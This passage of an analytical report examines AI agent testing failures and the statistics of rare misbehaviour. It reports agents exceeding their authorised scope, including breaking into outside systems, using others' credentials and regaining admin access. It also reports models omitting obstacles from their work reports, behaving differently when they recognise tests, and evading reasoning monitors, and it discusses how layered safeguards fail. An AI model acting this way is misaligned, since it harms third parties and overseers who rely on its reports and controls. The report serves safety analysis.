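A release assessment could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during the kind of test that developers run to prepare such an assessment. The main model was not intended for release, so its release assessment would never have been due. Some laws cover a developer's internal use of its models, but they usually rely on testing itself as the precaution.

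OpenAI's own framework partly covers development. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the company requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level for cybersecurity, regardless of its release plans. But OpenAI gave no model that rating until September. The company uses tests such as ExploitGym to help decide which safeguards a model needs, so in July the agents were taking the test before the company knew how much protection it required.

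Good testing increases the risk of loss of control, because a developer that carries out the elicitation the EU's Code of Practice requires, with the model's refusals switched off, may create a more dangerous system in its laboratory than it would ever sell.

A short assessment before each such test would help by listing the systems an agent could reach if the isolation failed, who is watching, what happens if a task turns out to be impossible, and which alerts require staff to stop the test. It could also include the named owner and incident plan that the older forms require. The assessment would not have revealed the unknown software flaws that the agents used, but an honest answer about who would stop the test, and when, might have changed what happened on 27 June.

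OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. When a monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof now falls on those who want to continue, as it did when Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check pilot. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's on-call staff had traced the alert to a test and let the test run.

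### Other tests that went out of bounds

The break-in was unusually large, but METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The table gives four examples. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic cases in July, and the two OpenAI cases come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Whose tests | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Agents in an unrelated research run used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face |
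| OpenAI, July | Agents running on a second unreleased model regained administrator access to a service inside the company |
| Anthropic, from April | Three models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions |

The UK institute's figure is especially useful because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, and with that many runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%. If the true rate was 8.2%, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of seeing none.

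Hacking tests invite agents to attack something, which makes it easier for them to attack the wrong thing, so an 8% rate in such a test does not mean that 8% of ordinary tasks go wrong. OpenAI calls its own case an outlier that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. But its customers will also give agents impossible tasks, probably without meaning to.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

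In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its most capable public model, because it did not meet safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), which cites The New York Times. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

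Testing worked here as its supporters hope, since OpenAI found a problem before customers had the model and cancelled a release planned for October. The law set no pass mark, and it sets none for New York's bias audits either, so the decision depended on the company's own standard and its willingness to apply it two months after an embarrassing failure.

OpenAI went ahead with other models from the same series. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it says is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version of Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows its users' intentions, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Comparing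 GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would show outsiders whether OpenAI had fixed the problem in seven weeks or accepted more of it.

### What a clean record is worth

Clean tests cannot prove that a model never misbehaves, any more than they can prove that it lacks a dangerous capability, but they do limit how often it is likely to misbehave. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is

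(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate *p* at which the chance of a clean record is still at least 5%.

| Runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 122 | 2.4% | 2,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

With many runs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that.

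If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a developer that tests the model 300 times has only a 3% chance of seeing it. Customers who use the model 100,000 times should expect to see it about ten times. The failures would therefore appear soon after release even if the developer had tested honestly and reported the result accurately.

Whether this matters depends on how serious the harm is. Ten badly formatted spreadsheets in 100,000 uses would be an excellent record, but ten break-ins at other companies would not be. To rule out a break-in rate that high, the developer would need about 30,000 test runs without a break-in. That many runs could be too expensive for tasks that take an agent hours or days, and any change to the model would weaken the evidence.

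After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This large difference is good evidence of improvement, but the 0% result is less reassuring if there were few runs. If GPT-6 Astra stayed within its target in 50 out of 50 runs, for example, its true rate of going beyond it could still be nearly 6%.

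The formula also assumes that runs do not affect one another, which was wrong in July. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. The chance that at least one agent starts a board is 0.1% in a trial of ten agents but 86% in a batch of 20,000, and hundreds of others may then join. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so small trials would have been a poor guide even if someone had been looking for the behaviour. A tester also cannot treat the 700 attackers as 700 separate failures, because most of them might not have attacked without the board.

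### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass any number of tests and still misbehave in use.

Tests also become much less informative when a model recognises only some of them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs that it takes to be real and never in runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of 300 tests, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognises 270 of them, only 30 are informative, and the chance falls to 26%. If no failures appear, the results then support an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate in real use, instead of about 1%. To make that correction, the developer would have to know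 how many tests the model had recognised, and a model's output doesn't always show this.

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train OpenAI's o3 model to reason about principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested, and the researchers' experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, while a lack of awareness increased it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests better, rather than from a lasting change in its behaviour.

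According to OpenAI's November findings, as thezvi quotes them, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside the findings on awareness.

Odd test results can have causes other than a model noticing that it is being tested. OpenAI's own biology tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra had regressed slightly at one level, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi's best guess is that the model noticed some of the tests and held back, but the two sets of tests may also have measured different skills. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would have to vary how much a test looks like a test while keeping the task the same.

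The agents in the Hugging Face break-in knew they were being tested and speculated at length about the scorer in their reasoning, and this made them behave worse. A model that recognises a test tends to do whatever it has learned that testers reward. It may behave unusually well if it expects a check on its honesty, or break into more than it should if it expects a score for breaking into software. A bad test result, like a good one, may therefore not reflect the failure rate in ordinary use.

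### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that they surround the model with other safeguards, so a rare failure has to get past several of them before it harms anyone. OpenAI's evidence from July partly supports this. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers' versions use, the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its current monitoring, in which another system reads an agent's written reasoning and actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

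A hundredfold reduction is impressive, but it would only lower a 48% rate to about 0.5%, or one run in 200. The claim about monitoring is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI used lessons from this incident to improve its monitors and then checked whether they would have caught the same incident. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had not seen.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. It is also putting risky work in more isolated environments and training models to stop safely when a task is broken. To see what several layers can achieve, suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in one run in 200, the monitor misses 10% of attempts, and the isolation fails to stop 10%.

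| How the safeguards fail | Escapes that nobody stops | Expected in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 20,000 runs | 5 |
| Always together | 1 in 2,000 runs | 50 |

The layers might well fail together, because an agent skilled enough to find an unknown flaw in its environment may also be good at hiding what it is doing. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Thezvi expects such monitoring to lose its value where it matters most. He thinks that for now, monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

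A safety case is one way to test these arguments. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and oil rigs. Before continuing to train an AI model, a developer might have to show that if an agent attacked its environment, staff would stop it before it reached anyone else's computers. Critics can try to refute a claim like this, whereas in the impact assessments covered in earlier sections, organisations mostly just describe risks.

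Instructing a model to try to escape also avoids part of the rare-event problem, because the developer can count how often the safeguards work without waiting for the model to misbehave. If they stop all of 300 varied attempts, the miss rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. OpenAI is developing automated attacks of this kind on its own research systems. However, the next agent may try something that is not among the 300, and a model that can deliberately underperform might not try its hardest during the test.

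OpenAI applied a version of this reasoning when it put its largest planned training run on hold to test its safeguards and gather more evidence about its models' behaviour. The run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account of the break-in on 26 August. OpenAI says the delay was expensive, but its fixes were reviewed by its own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. The July investigation is a partial model for this. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data when they asked. But their agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and planned fixes, which a safety case would depend on.
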